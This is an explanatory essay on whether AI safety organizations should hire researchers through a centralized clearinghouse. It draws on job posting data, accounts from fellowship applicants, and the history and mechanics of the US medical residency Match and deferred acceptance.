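# Should AI safety organizations adopt a centralized matching system for hiring researchers?

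## How AI safety researchers are hired today

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. People in the field test models for dangerous abilities, study how models work internally, look for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, and advise governments. As in most professions, each organization advertises, reads applications, interviews and makes offers on its own timetable, so applicants go through a separate process for each employer.

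In the United States, most new doctors get their first hospital posts through a clearinghouse, or centralized match, which collects ranked lists from applicants and employers and assigns the posts by a fixed rule. Whether AI safety organizations would gain from hiring researchers this way depends on how many posts there currently are, when they open and on what terms. It also depends on why good applicants go without suitable work, since a better hiring process can fix only some of the possible causes.

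### Who hires, and how many

The employers fall into four groups. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do research and testing. Governments have set up bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. University groups make up the rest.

The job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is probably the best public record of openings. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analyzed the AI safety and security postings on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. They came from 540 organizations and averaged about 1,200 a year. The board had tagged 43% of them, or a little over 500 a year, as needing research skills.

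| Employer | Postings in three years | Of which tagged "research" |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 239 |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 |
| Government bodies | 386 | 186 |
| Universities | 229 | 196 |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 745 |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the labeled postings. Zurek labeled only the organizations whose type was easy to tell, and left out many small companies. No group of employers dominates the labeled research postings. Anthropic had 253 postings of all kinds and the UK AI Security Institute had 215, while the average organization posted about seven jobs in three years.

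These figures miss some jobs and overcount others. Organizations fill many positions in closed rounds without posting them on a job board, and Zurek expects senior roles to be badly underrepresented. But some employers post the same job twice, and "research" includes policy research (414 postings carried both tags). The current rate is also likely above the three-year average, since 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gave a monthly average of 63 AI-related roles in 2023 and 105 in 2024.

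*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the latest careful estimate of the field's size, put the total in September 2025 at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Its author searched for organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Technical headcount had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 750 by the autumn of 2026.

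The count is rough. The technical list includes Apart Research twice. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there do relevant work. An academic who works on technical safety made the opposite, and seemingly more important, complaint that the method finds people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations but misses everyone doing the same research elsewhere. The author accepted this, so the number for technical research is better read as a minimum.

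Of the 70 technical entries on the same list, 39 have five people or fewer. An organization that small may hire one researcher in a year, or none, and may not know in January whether it will have the money to hire in June.

### Fellowships and permanent jobs

Talk of "the AI safety job market" runs together two stages of a career that work quite differently.

Many newcomers start with a fellowship, a fixed period of supervised research. The best known is probably MATS, which pairs fellows with established researchers. MATS (2026) set a June 7 application deadline for its autumn 2026 cohort, which runs for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. Fellows receive a stipend of $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, each with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its selection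 data. Applicants choose among streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors, and the mentors pick their own fellows.

AI companies run fellowships too. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Applications are open all year, but each cohort has a deadline (October 18 for the January cohort). Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic, so the program also lets the company assess potential hires over several months.

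*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni of multiple fellowship programs, gives a preliminary figure of around 80% still working in AI safety. The share who went straight from a fellowship to a job may be lower, because some alumni moved on to another fellowship, including 13 who went directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time online program.

By one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year, while the 80,000 Hours job board lists about 500 research postings a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many jobs aren't posted on the board and some fellows complete two programs or return to a degree, but these factors probably don't account for all of it.

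Employers do not hire for permanent jobs in cohorts. They mostly fill them year-round, as money and need arise, and they negotiate pay. *Notes on the Industry Job Search*, a detailed recent account, describes how a researcher finishing a doctorate at the University of Washington interviewed at 11 companies. The search took 57 interviews, 46 further calls with recruiters and 16 conversations after offers had arrived. Recruiters told the researcher that they did not expect their first offer to be accepted. These were general AI research jobs, not safety jobs, but safety teams at large AI companies probably recruit in some of the same ways.

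Employers also look for more experience when filling permanent jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a tally of 69 open roles at eight safety organizations in mid-2026, found many times more roles with explicitly senior titles than roles marked as entry-level. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

A clearinghouse requires applicants to rank posts, which they can do sensibly only if the posts are on offer at the same time and the terms of each are known. Fellowships already come close to meeting these conditions, because their start dates are fixed, their stipends are public and each program fills dozens of places at once. A permanent job that opens in March, at a salary the employer will set after the interviews, does not meet them unless the employer changes how it hires.

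### Too many applications

Congestion means having too many applications, interviews or offers to process in the time available. If two staff members have a week to read 900 applications for three posts, they will skim, and will reject some of the best applicants because of a dull first paragraph.

Fellowships show plain signs of this. Some receive thousands of applications per cohort, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. On the applicants' side, the evidence consists of individual accounts, of which one is unusually precise. An undergraduate-level researcher who applied to seven programs in the 2025–26 season logged the hours for each:

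| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 15.5 to 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (internship) | 3 | Pending at the time of writing |

The total is just over 60 hours. Astra's figure is a range because the program accepted the applicant's coding test from MATS, which saved two hours. Thirteen of the 22 hours for MATS went into separate applications to individual streams. These figures come from one successful applicant's log. Someone whom every program rejected in the first round would have spent far less time.

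Another applicant, who reached MATS after rejections from several other programs, complained more about the timing of the work than the total hours. The applicant wrote that programs tend to set second-round deadlines on the same weekend, and that a week is enough to complete one program's second round but not several. Good candidates therefore either submit weaker work or drop the less prestigious program. This is hardest on people with full-time jobs. Reading up on ten mentors, at 20 minutes each, also takes more than three hours before the applicant starts on the questions. This too is a single account, but the problem it describes doesn't depend on the writer's particular circumstances.

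Applying can take even longer. Someone who won a place in the autumn 2026 MATS cohort estimated spending 35 to 40 hours in total, more than half of it on essays for nine streams, and later thought three to five streams would have been wiser. Applicants therefore cause some of the congestion themselves, because each responds to poor odds at any one place by applying widely, which worsens the odds for everyone.

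### Short deadlines and early offers

An exploding offer is a job offer that expires before the applicant knows what other offers they will get. Suppose a nonprofit wants an answer by Friday, but the candidate's last interview at a company is the following Tuesday. The candidate has to either accept the nonprofit's job or give it up for an unknown chance of a better one, and the nonprofit may hire someone who would have turned it down a week later.

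The best-publicized cases of exploding offers come from the wider competition for AI researchers. In July 2025, OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, accused Meta of making OpenAI employees offers that expired within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Head of Recruiting says Meta's hiring tactics "reek of desperation"* (2025). He later walked back some of the language. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* describes an internal OpenAI memo from the same period, obtained by WIRED, that advised staff to resist pressure and "ridiculous exploding offers." Both statements come from OpenAI, which was losing staff to Meta. They also concern experienced staff whom a rival wanted to poach, a quite different situation from a small safety nonprofit hiring a researcher.

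*Notes on the Industry Job Search* reports that most deadlines were flexible, because recruiters know that candidates have other processes to finish, but warns of "notorious exceptions." Among the fellowships, the person who joined MATS in autumn 2026 had only a few days to accept and rushed to withdraw from a master's program and cancel housing in another city. This does not quite fit the definition of an exploding offer, because the other fellowships had already rejected them and they already had the master's place. These anecdotes show that exploding offers occur among AI companies, but not how often safety organizations make them.

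Unraveling happens when employers hire earlier and earlier to get ahead of their rivals. If one laboratory makes offers to doctoral students in their final spring, a competitor makes them the autumn before. After a few rounds, both are choosing students two years from finishing, with very little evidence of what they can do.

Published dates do not show whether AI safety employers are recruiting earlier each year to beat one another to candidates. MATS asked for applications to its autumn program a little under four months before it started, and Anthropic asks for applications to its January program less than three months ahead. These intervals are short, but one year's dates cannot show whether they are growing. Permanent jobs have no common hiring season, so employers have no shared date to get ahead of. They could still compete to be early by recruiting people during fellowships. A company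 that has watched a fellow work for four months can make an offer before other employers know how good the fellow is. That may be excellent for both of them, but it may also take a strong researcher off the market before other teams can consider them. Anthropic's 35% figure is compatible with either reading.

### Poor matches

A mismatch here means that an employer doesn't hire an applicant even though both would have preferred that match to the one they got. For example, a specialist in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) might accept a job testing chatbots because that offer came first, while an interpretability team that wanted this person hires its third choice.

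Nobody can count how often an applicant and an employer who want to work together fail to match, because that requires knowing what both sides wanted, and employers do not publish their rankings. The applicant who kept the log of hours came close to being such a case. SPAR rejected the applicant from every project, and two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch to ask what had happened. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, which SPAR then corrected. If the mentors had not written, the applicant would have missed a place with a mentor who was willing to take them.

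In a job advertisement for someone to run its candidate database, 80,000 Hours (2026) disclosed that roughly half the people eventually hired in its headhunting searches had never been in that database. This suggests that even headhunters with a large database don't know about many of the people employers end up wanting. Finding people is part of allocation in a broad sense, but this figure is not evidence that employers hired the wrong people. A clearinghouse would not have found the missing candidates either unless they had chosen to enter it.

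Programs also disagree about the same person. Astra and ERA wanted the applicant whom MATS turned down. Eight MATS streams, Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship rejected the autumn 2026 fellow, who then got one of the streams near the top of the list. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because selectors with little time make errors, and some probably reflects real differences in what mentors need. A matching rule can use those differences to send each person where both sides care most, but it can't correct selectors' errors, which carry over into the matches.

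### The possible remedies

A full clearinghouse is the most ambitious solution to these problems. The least demanding is for employers to agree on a date before which none of them will require an answer to an offer. This needs no software or common standard of quality. It targets exploding offers and unraveling but doesn't reduce the number of applications, and it works only if employers keep the agreement even when they are about to lose a candidate they badly want.

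With a common application, several employers accept the same form or assessment, but each still makes its own offers. This could save applicants considerable time, judging by how much of those 60 hours went into answering similar questions. The effect on employers is less certain, because they will receive more applications if applying takes less effort.

Preference signals let applicants show which employers interest them most. Each applicant receives a small number of tokens and can send them to those employers. Because tokens are scarce, sending one shows a particular interest that an enthusiastic cover letter does not, and the employer can read those applications first.

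In a clearinghouse, employers don't make individual offers. After interviews, applicants and employers each submit a rank-order list of the partners they would accept, and an algorithm, usually a version of deferred acceptance, makes all the matches at once. This eliminates congestion at the offer stage and, if members don't hire outside the system, exploding offers. Interviews remain, because people have to meet before they can rank each other, and so does most of the work that applicants describe. Employers must also agree to a calendar, set their terms in advance and accept whomever the algorithm assigns them from their list, which is a lot of control for a five-person nonprofit to give up.

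### A shortage of people, or of good allocation?

All four remedies are meant for a field where suitable researchers and jobs exist but are not being matched. If AI safety organizations are short of suitable researchers, matching applicants to jobs differently will not help much.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews that John Teichman, a researcher at MATS, held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. His main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Many talented juniors are entering the field, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops, and organizations that grow too fast overload the seniors they have. Organizations therefore become extremely selective and look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once.

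This account was based on impressions rather than survey data, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are valuable. Still, it agrees with the four-year median in the job advertisements and with the surplus of fellows over postings. On its face, it weakens the case for a match, because an employer who thinks no applicant is good enough to work unsupervised will leave them all off its list, and the post will go unfilled. A match also cannot remove the internal headcount limits that, some large organizations told Teichman, stopped teams from hiring even when they had the capacity to take people on. For jobs that put safety research into production systems, AI companies draw heavily on engineers they already employ, who would never go through an outside clearinghouse.

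The likely trend does not help either. The organizations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes it over, and more people with good judgment about which research is worth doing. (When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.)

A reasonable counterargument is that if supervision is the scarce resource, it matters more who gets each supervised place. Giving a senior researcher's one free place to the second-best candidate wastes supervision that the field cannot quickly replace. This argument supports careful allocation of fellowships, which offer places in cohorts with fixed dates. Its strength depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, which the interviews suggest employers have trouble judging.

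Employers told Teichman that they most trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Some organizations thought three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people, though they would produce less research. Several wanted mentors to evaluate departing fellows using a standard, structured form.

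These are requests for better information about candidates, which a clearinghouse does not produce. It takes each employer's ranking as given. If an employer ranks an excellent but timid researcher ninth after a bad half-hour interview, the algorithm treats that ranking as what the employer wants.

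## The US medical residency match and how deferred acceptance works

New doctors in the United States train for several years as hospital residents before they practice on their own. They get these posts through the Match, a yearly clearinghouse run by a private nonprofit, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). The Match dates from the early 1950s, and clearinghouses for dentists, pharmacists and psychologists now use versions of its algorithm. Hospitals and medical schools adopted it only after decades of trying to agree on dates for offers. Agreeing on dates is also the least demanding remedy open to AI safety employers.

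### How hospitals came to adopt a clearinghouse

Hospitals began offering internships, then the name for the first year of training, around 1900. They had more places than there were graduates to fill them, and interns were cheap labor, so hospitals competed by making appointments slightly earlier than their rivals. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, by the economist Alvin Roth (1984), reports that by 1939 hospitals were making most appointments around Christmas of the final year of medical school. By 1944 the usual date was the start of the third year, two years before the job began, and even second-year students were asking about posts. Hospitals were choosing interns without seeing their final grades.

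Every hospital would have preferred that all hospitals appoint interns late, but each did better by going a little earlier than its competitors, so voluntary efforts to delay failed. In 1926 the Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April and hoped others would do the same, but it soon gave up. In the 1940s New York City's medical schools agreed to hold back letters of recommendation, but quickly dropped the rule when they found that hospitals in two neighboring cities were filling all their places before the end of students' third year.

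In 1945, medical schools stopped the drift toward earlier appointments with a national agreement not to release transcripts or references before a set date. Hospitals could not easily judge students without them, and appointments moved later at once. The agreement held because the schools, unlike the hospitals, gained nothing from early hiring and had little reason to cheat. AI safety has no third party in this position. A researcher's papers and code are often public, and nobody could withhold them until an agreed date.

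Fixing the date on which offers began created trouble over when they had to be answered. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital and a place on the waiting list at a second-choice one would delay answering for as long as possible. If the student then declined, the hospital might find that its own reserve candidates had gone elsewhere. Some students accepted a post and backed out when a better one came. The associations of schools and hospitals kept changing the time allowed for a decision:

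| Year of the rule | Time students had to decide |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 10 days |
| 1946 | A week, from a common offer date of July 1 |
| 1949 | No guaranteed time after offers arrived by telegram at 12:01 a.m. |
| 1950 | 12 hours, with a ban on telephone calls in the meantime |

The hospitals' association had rejected a 12-hour wait in 1949 as too long, so rules meant to give students time to choose ended up permitting exploding offers nationwide. As many as a quarter of hospitals had also reportedly violated the 1946 rules.

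The underlying problem was congestion, because a hospital could approach its next candidate only after the previous one had refused. The American market for clinical psychologists later had the same problem. *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (Kagel and Roth) describes how psychology employers made all their offers by telephone on a single day, under rules very similar to deferred acceptance. Calls were quick, but there still wasn't time for all the offers and refusals, so employers pressed candidates to commit beforehand. Psychology moved to a clearinghouse in 1999.

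In 1950, the medical associations agreed on a plan in which students and hospitals would handle applications and interviews as before, then send rank-order lists to a central bureau. A trial run in 1950–51 assigned no posts, and students found a serious flaw in its algorithm. The bureau replaced the algorithm before placing interns in 1951–52.

Participation was voluntary, yet over 95% of eligible students and hospitals joined in the first years. In the first year the bureau matched 98% of 5,681 students, 84% of them to the hospital they ranked first. The algorithm only partly explains those figures, since hospitals offered 10,414 posts, almost two for every student.

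### The Match in 2026

The Match is now far larger, and applicants outnumber posts. These totals come from NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026):

| | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Applicants registered | 53,373 |
| Applicants who submitted a final rank-order list | 48,050 |
| Posts offered | 44,344 |
| Posts filled by the algorithm | 41,482 (93.5%) |
| First-year posts filled | 38,354 of 41,126 |
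| Applicants with a list who got a first-year post | 79.8% |

Match rates varied widely among groups of applicants. Among final-year students at MD-granting US medical schools, 93.5% matched to a first-year post, compared with 56.4% of foreign citizens who had trained abroad. The algorithm left 2,862 posts empty, and nearly all went into a follow-up round that week for unmatched applicants.

NRMP (2026) counted 6,809 program tracks. Each track submits its own list and has six or seven posts on average. A MATS cohort is less than 1/300 the size of the Match, and some of the reassuring findings about the Match depend on its size.

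### How deferred acceptance works

In deferred acceptance, participants on one side propose to those on the other in order of preference, and each recipient holds the best proposal received so far. No match is final until the proposals stop. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962, without knowing that the hospitals' bureau had been using an equivalent procedure for ten years. Gale learned this in 1976 from a physician who had heard him give a talk.

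Suppose that three applicants want posts at three hospitals, each with one post to fill, and that they submit these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | X | Z | Y |
| Chi | Y | X | Z |
| Hospital X | Chi | Ben | Ana |
| Hospital Y | Ana | Chi | Ben |
| Hospital Z | Ana | Ben | Chi |

The applicants propose, and the algorithm runs as follows.

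1. Ana and Ben apply to X, and Chi applies to Y. X prefers Ben to Ana, so it holds Ben and rejects Ana. Y holds Chi.
2. Ana applies to Y, her second choice. Y prefers her to Chi, so it holds Ana and rejects Chi.
3. Chi applies to X. X prefers Chi to Ben, so it holds Chi and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Z, which has nobody and holds Ben. No applicant is left without a place, so the proposals stop and the matches become final.

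Ana goes to Y, Ben to Z and Chi to X. In the real Match, a computer runs these steps on the submitted lists, and nobody sees the tentative matches.

A matching is stable if nobody has an unacceptable partner and there is no blocking pair, meaning an applicant and a hospital who would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In this matching, Ana and Ben would prefer X and Chi would prefer Y, but X and Y already have their first choices, Chi and Ana. No hospital that an applicant would prefer is willing to switch, so there is no blocking pair.

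Gale and Shapley used the algorithm to prove that a stable matching exists for any set of lists in a market of this simple kind. The algorithm must stop because no applicant applies to the same hospital twice. If an applicant prefers some hospital to her final match, she must already have applied there and been rejected, either because the hospital found her unacceptable or because it had someone it preferred. A hospital drops the person it is holding only for someone it prefers, so the hospital that rejected her still doesn't want her at the end.

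### What one early offer does

Suppose Z makes Ana an offer a month before the lists are due and wants an answer by that evening. Ana doesn't know how X and Y will rank her, so she accepts. The others go through the clearinghouse without her. Ben applies to X and Chi applies to Y, and each hospital keeps its only applicant.

| | Without the early offer | With the early offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y (second choice) | Z (third choice) |
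| Ben | Z (second choice) | X (first choice) |
| Chi | X (second choice) | Y (first choice) |
| Hospital X | Chi (first choice) | Ben (second choice) |
| Hospital Y | Ana (first choice) | Chi (second choice) |
| Hospital Z | Ben (second choice) | Ana (first choice) |

Z gains, while Ana, X and Y lose. Ben and Chi also gain, because Ana no longer competes with Chi for Y. An exploding offer can therefore help some applicants, even though it harms the person who accepts it and the employers who waited.

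Ana and Y are now a blocking pair, because she prefers Y to Z and Y prefers her to Chi. If they talk before the job starts, she has a reason to break her promise to Z, as some interns did in the late 1940s. If she keeps her promise, Y has a reason to approach next year's best candidate before Z does, which starts the unraveling.

Ana could have safely refused Z's offer if she had known that Z would still rank her first, because Z would then have taken her if X and Y both turned her down. The offer works because she cannot be sure of this. Z may also hint that it will rank her lower if she refuses, though carrying out the threat would gain Z nothing. A stable match ensures that no applicant and employer could both have done better by dealing privately, but it cannot stop an employer from frightening an applicant into a deal that is bad for her. To prevent this, either applicants have to understand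 and trust the system, or employers need an enforceable rule against early offers.

### Why applicants can rank honestly

The students who objected to the 1950 trial run had noticed that ranking hospitals honestly could get them a worse match. The algorithm worked in stages, and each match was final. It first matched students and hospitals that had ranked each other first. It then matched any remaining pair in which the student had ranked the hospital first and the hospital had ranked the student second. After that, it matched pairs in which the student had ranked the hospital second and the hospital had ranked the student first.

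With the lists above, no pair puts each other first. The second stage gives X to Ben and Y to Chi. By the time the algorithm reaches Ana's second choice, Y is filled, even though Y ranked her first, and she has to take Z. If she had falsely put Y first, she would have got Y at once. Students therefore had to guess which hospitals were realistic, because listing an unlikely hospital first could make them lose a good second choice.

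Under deferred acceptance, Ana loses nothing by ranking X first, even if X is unlikely to take her. X rejects her, so she applies to Y, which drops Chi to take her. Y compares Ana and Chi the same way regardless of who applied first. Moving Y up her list would not raise her in Y's ranking, and listing only X would leave her without a post. National Matching Services, a company that runs matches of this kind, therefore tells applicants in *How It Works* to rank by preference and ignore their chances.

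This reasoning is only a sketch of the proof. Roth proved in 1982 that when applicants propose and each wants one post, the algorithm is strategy-proof for them, meaning that no applicant can gain by submitting a false list, whatever lists everyone else submits. He also proved that no stable procedure can be strategy-proof for both sides at once, or for hospitals with several posts to fill. Employers may therefore sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

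The guarantee covers only the ranking. Applicants have to decide much earlier where to apply and interview, and that decision still depends on guessing where they have a realistic chance. Residency applicants have responded by applying to more and more programs.

### The redesign of the 1990s

The algorithm of 1951 was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. In a simple market with strict rankings, the side that proposes gets the best result it could have in any stable matching, and the other side gets its worst. Suppose Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, while X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ana. If the applicants propose, each gets their first choice. If the hospitals propose, each hospital gets its first choice and both applicants get their second. Both results are stable. (In the earlier example with three hospitals, the result is the same whoever proposes.)

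By the mid-1990s many medical students believed that the Match worked against them, and student groups campaigned for a different algorithm. The NRMP's board commissioned a new design in 1995 and adopted it in 1997, and the Match first used it in March 1998. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by its designers Roth and Peranson, describes an algorithm in which applicants propose and which also handles couples and other linked posts. Roth and Peranson ran the old and new algorithms on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996.

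The choice of proposing side mattered very little. National Matching Services, the company where Peranson worked, cites the same research and says the choice affected about 0.1% of matches. That is around 20 of the roughly 20,000 posts then filled each year. The controversy perhaps mattered more for confidence in the Match than for which jobs applicants got.

Roth and Peranson attribute the small effect of which side proposes to short preference lists. Because interviews take time and money, each applicant can interview at only a small fraction of programs, and when lists are short, there are fewer stable matchings as the market grows. This explanation applies less well to a small match. If 30 researchers could each rank most of 15 employers, the choice of proposing side might affect a noticeable share of them, and the employers would have to agree in advance on who proposes.

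Changing which side proposes does not help unpopular employers fill their posts. Roth proved that when all rankings are strict and there are no couples, every stable matching fills the same posts and places the same applicants, and only the pairings differ. A rural hospital that has an empty post under one stable algorithm would have it under any other, and so would a little-known AI safety nonprofit that few applicants rank.

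### Couples

The proof that a stable matching exists assumes that each applicant cares only about their own post, but couples care about the pair of posts they get and usually want both in the same city. In 1970 about 10% of new American medical graduates were women, and as that share rose, more doctors married one another.

*Mathematics, Computer Science and Economics of Market and Mechanism Design* (Roth, 2023) describes how the Match's first procedure for couples served them badly. One partner had to be the "leading member" and went through the match as if single. The algorithm then removed every post outside that partner's new community from the other partner's list. A couple who would have been happy with their second choices in Boston could end up in Chicago, one with a first choice and the other with a post that neither wanted. Many couples left the Match and negotiated directly with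 hospitals. Partly because of this, participation fell from about 95% to 85%.

From 1983 couples could rank pairs of posts, which removed that defect. Even then, a stable matching may not exist. Roth proved this with an example of two couples and four hospitals. He checked all 24 possible assignments and found a blocking arrangement in each. A smaller example shows how this happens.

Hospitals P and Q have one post each. Dev and Eli are a couple who will accept only one arrangement, with Dev at P and Eli at Q. Fay is single and prefers P to Q. P prefers Dev to Fay, and Q prefers Fay to Eli. If the couple take both posts, Fay has no post and Q would rather have her than Eli. If Fay takes Q, the couple withdraw and P is empty, so Fay moves there. But then Q is empty and would rather have Eli than nobody, and P still prefers Dev to Fay, so the couple take both posts again and no arrangement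 is stable.

In practice, this has not stopped the Match from working. In 2026, 1,258 couples took part, making up about 5% of applicants who submitted a rank list, and NRMP reports a match rate of 93.0% for them. Roth and Peranson found that the theory of simple matching markets approximated the Match well, despite its couples and linked positions.

AI safety employers could create the same difficulty. A five-person nonprofit might want a junior engineer only if it also hires someone senior to supervise the engineer. It cannot express this condition by ranking individuals, and if the algorithm allows such conditions, a stable matching may not exist. Because supervisors are so scarce, these conditions may be more common in AI safety than couples are in medicine.

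### Evidence that stability matters

A clearinghouse could be useful simply because it makes everyone decide on the same day. British hospitals unintentionally provided a test of whether stability adds anything to that.

By the late 1960s they were hiring students up to a year and a half before graduation. A royal commission recommended central matching, and many regions introduced it. Nobody then knew that the choice of algorithm mattered, so the regions devised their own. Roth compared them in 1990 and 1991, and his 2023 lecture gives the outcomes:

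| Scheme | Stable? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | Yes | Yes |
| Cardiff | Yes | Yes |
| Cambridge | No | Yes |
| London Hospital | No | Yes |
| Edinburgh, from 1967 | No | No |
| Birmingham | No | No |
| Newcastle | No | No |
| Sheffield | No | No |

Newcastle's rule shows how an unstable scheme can fail. It multiplied the student's ranking of the hospital by the hospital's ranking of the student, and made the matches with the lowest products first. Ties went to the pair in which the student had the higher choice. With the lists from the main example, Ana and Y have a product of two, but so do Ben and X, and Chi and Y. The tie-break gives X to Ben and Y to Chi, which leaves Ana with Z. (Birmingham, where ties went the hospital's way, would have found the stable matching for these lists, but not for all others.)

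Ana and Y can prevent this result by talking beforehand. If she agrees to put Y first, the product of their rankings is one and the scheme matches them before anyone else. Many people in Newcastle seem to have realized this. Kagel and Roth report that by the time the region abandoned its scheme in 1981, 80% of the preferences submitted named only a mutual first choice, a sign that students and hospitals had already made their deals. They still submitted lists confirming those deals because participation was compulsory.

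Eight schemes is a small sample. Four of them lasted, including both stable ones, which would happen about one time in five if the four survivors were chosen at random. Edinburgh is stronger evidence because it tried both kinds of algorithm and only the stable one survived. Still, the regions differed in ways nobody measured, and two unstable schemes also lasted, so stability is not strictly necessary for a scheme to survive.

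Stability isn't sufficient for a match to last either. The lecture lists about 30 stable matches in American medical specialties with only one failure, but Vancouver law firms left a stable match in 1995, and dentists who specialize in gum disease left another in 1997. Kagel and Roth conclude that a clearinghouse can stop unraveling if it produces stable matchings, if it can enforce compliance at every stage, or if employers lose more than they gain by hiring early.

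To rule out differences between regions, they built small markets in a laboratory. In each market, six people played firms and six played workers, and half of each group had "high productivity." A match with a high-productivity partner paid about $15, and one with a low-productivity partner about $5. These payoffs varied by up to $1 either way depending on the particular partner, so each person had their own first, second and third choices. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

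Each market had three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second, and nothing in the last. A firm could make only one offer per period, so if two firms approached the same worker in the last period, at least one would fail and have no time to try anyone else. Paying $2 to avoid that risk was sensible for a firm that stood to lose $15. Everyone would have been better off if the same matches had all happened in the last period.

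After participants had gained experience in this market, the experimenters added a clearinghouse in the last period for anyone still unmatched. Some groups got Newcastle's algorithm and others got the stable kind used in Edinburgh. All groups received the same information about the clearinghouse, and only the algorithm differed.

At first, matches happened only slightly later under both clearinghouses. But some people who tried to match early failed to find a partner and so ended up in the clearinghouse. Matches then gradually moved toward the last period under the stable algorithm, while early matching persisted under Newcastle's because participants' experience with it gave them more reason to match early when they could. Kagel and Roth report this pattern for markets in which ending up with the wrong type of partner cost far more than matching early.

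The experiment supports the causal claim that the algorithm alone can make the difference, which the British comparison cannot establish by itself. It does not show how large the effect would be in a real profession. The participants knew what each partner was worth to them, so there were no interviews and no risk of misjudging a candidate. The experimenters also chose how much congestion there was and how much participants lost by matching early. Neither amount is known for AI safety hiring.

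Because the change was gradual, many early offers in the first year of a match among AI safety employers would not show that the match had failed. Organizers would need to see whether those who used it were more willing to wait the following year.

### The conditions that helped the Match

Residency training has a common start date of July 1, according to NRMP chief operating officer Laurie Curtin in the American Medical Association's *Meet Your Match* (2025). Hospitals can therefore fill all their posts in one round without leaving any vacant for months.

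The posts were also fairly similar, especially in the early decades. A hospital program typically offered several identical first-year places, and a student could compare them with first-year places elsewhere. Roth noted in 1984 that posts for more advanced residents varied more and that the market for those posts was having difficulties like those of the 1940s. AI safety research posts vary more than either. Two jobs with the same title can involve unrelated research, and much of each job's value depends on one supervisor.

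When the central bureau began, hospitals already set pay and duties in advance instead of negotiating them with individual candidates, so they did not have to give up bargaining to join. Dotson and Curtin, in *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education*, say that NRMP requires programs to disclose their contracts but does not set their terms or forbid discussion of pay. Curtin's position gives her an interest in defending the Match, and there is a long antitrust dispute over whether it holds down residents' pay. By contrast, employers filling permanent AI safety jobs mostly negotiate pay.

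Finally, participation was over 95%, so a student who refused an early offer could expect nearly all the other posts to still be available, and a hospital that waited could expect the same of students. An AI safety match would start with no participants, and the large AI companies, which can pay more and hire at any time of year, probably have the least reason to join. If they stayed out, a nonprofit that waited for match day could lose its first choice, as Y lost Ana.

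## Too many applications and interviews before the residency match

The Match deals only with the last stage of hiring. Before the algorithm runs, applicants choose where to apply, programs read the applications, and both sides spend months interviewing. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, credits the Match with ending congestion in offers, but says that electronic application systems have since led to congestion in applications and interviews and, lately, to lawsuits over the application platforms.

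### How applications multiplied

In the early 1990s most programs had their own application forms, which students had to request one at a time, and the median student applied to 12 programs. *Application Fever* (Carmody, Rosman and Carlson, 2021) traces the growth in applications since then to two changes. After 1992 the Match had fewer posts than active applicants. In 1996 medical students began using the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), a common application run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which made it easy to apply to many programs at once.

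| Average applications per applicant | US medical graduates | International graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70 | 139 |
| 2026 | 53.7 (MD), 68.2 (DO) | 114.3 |

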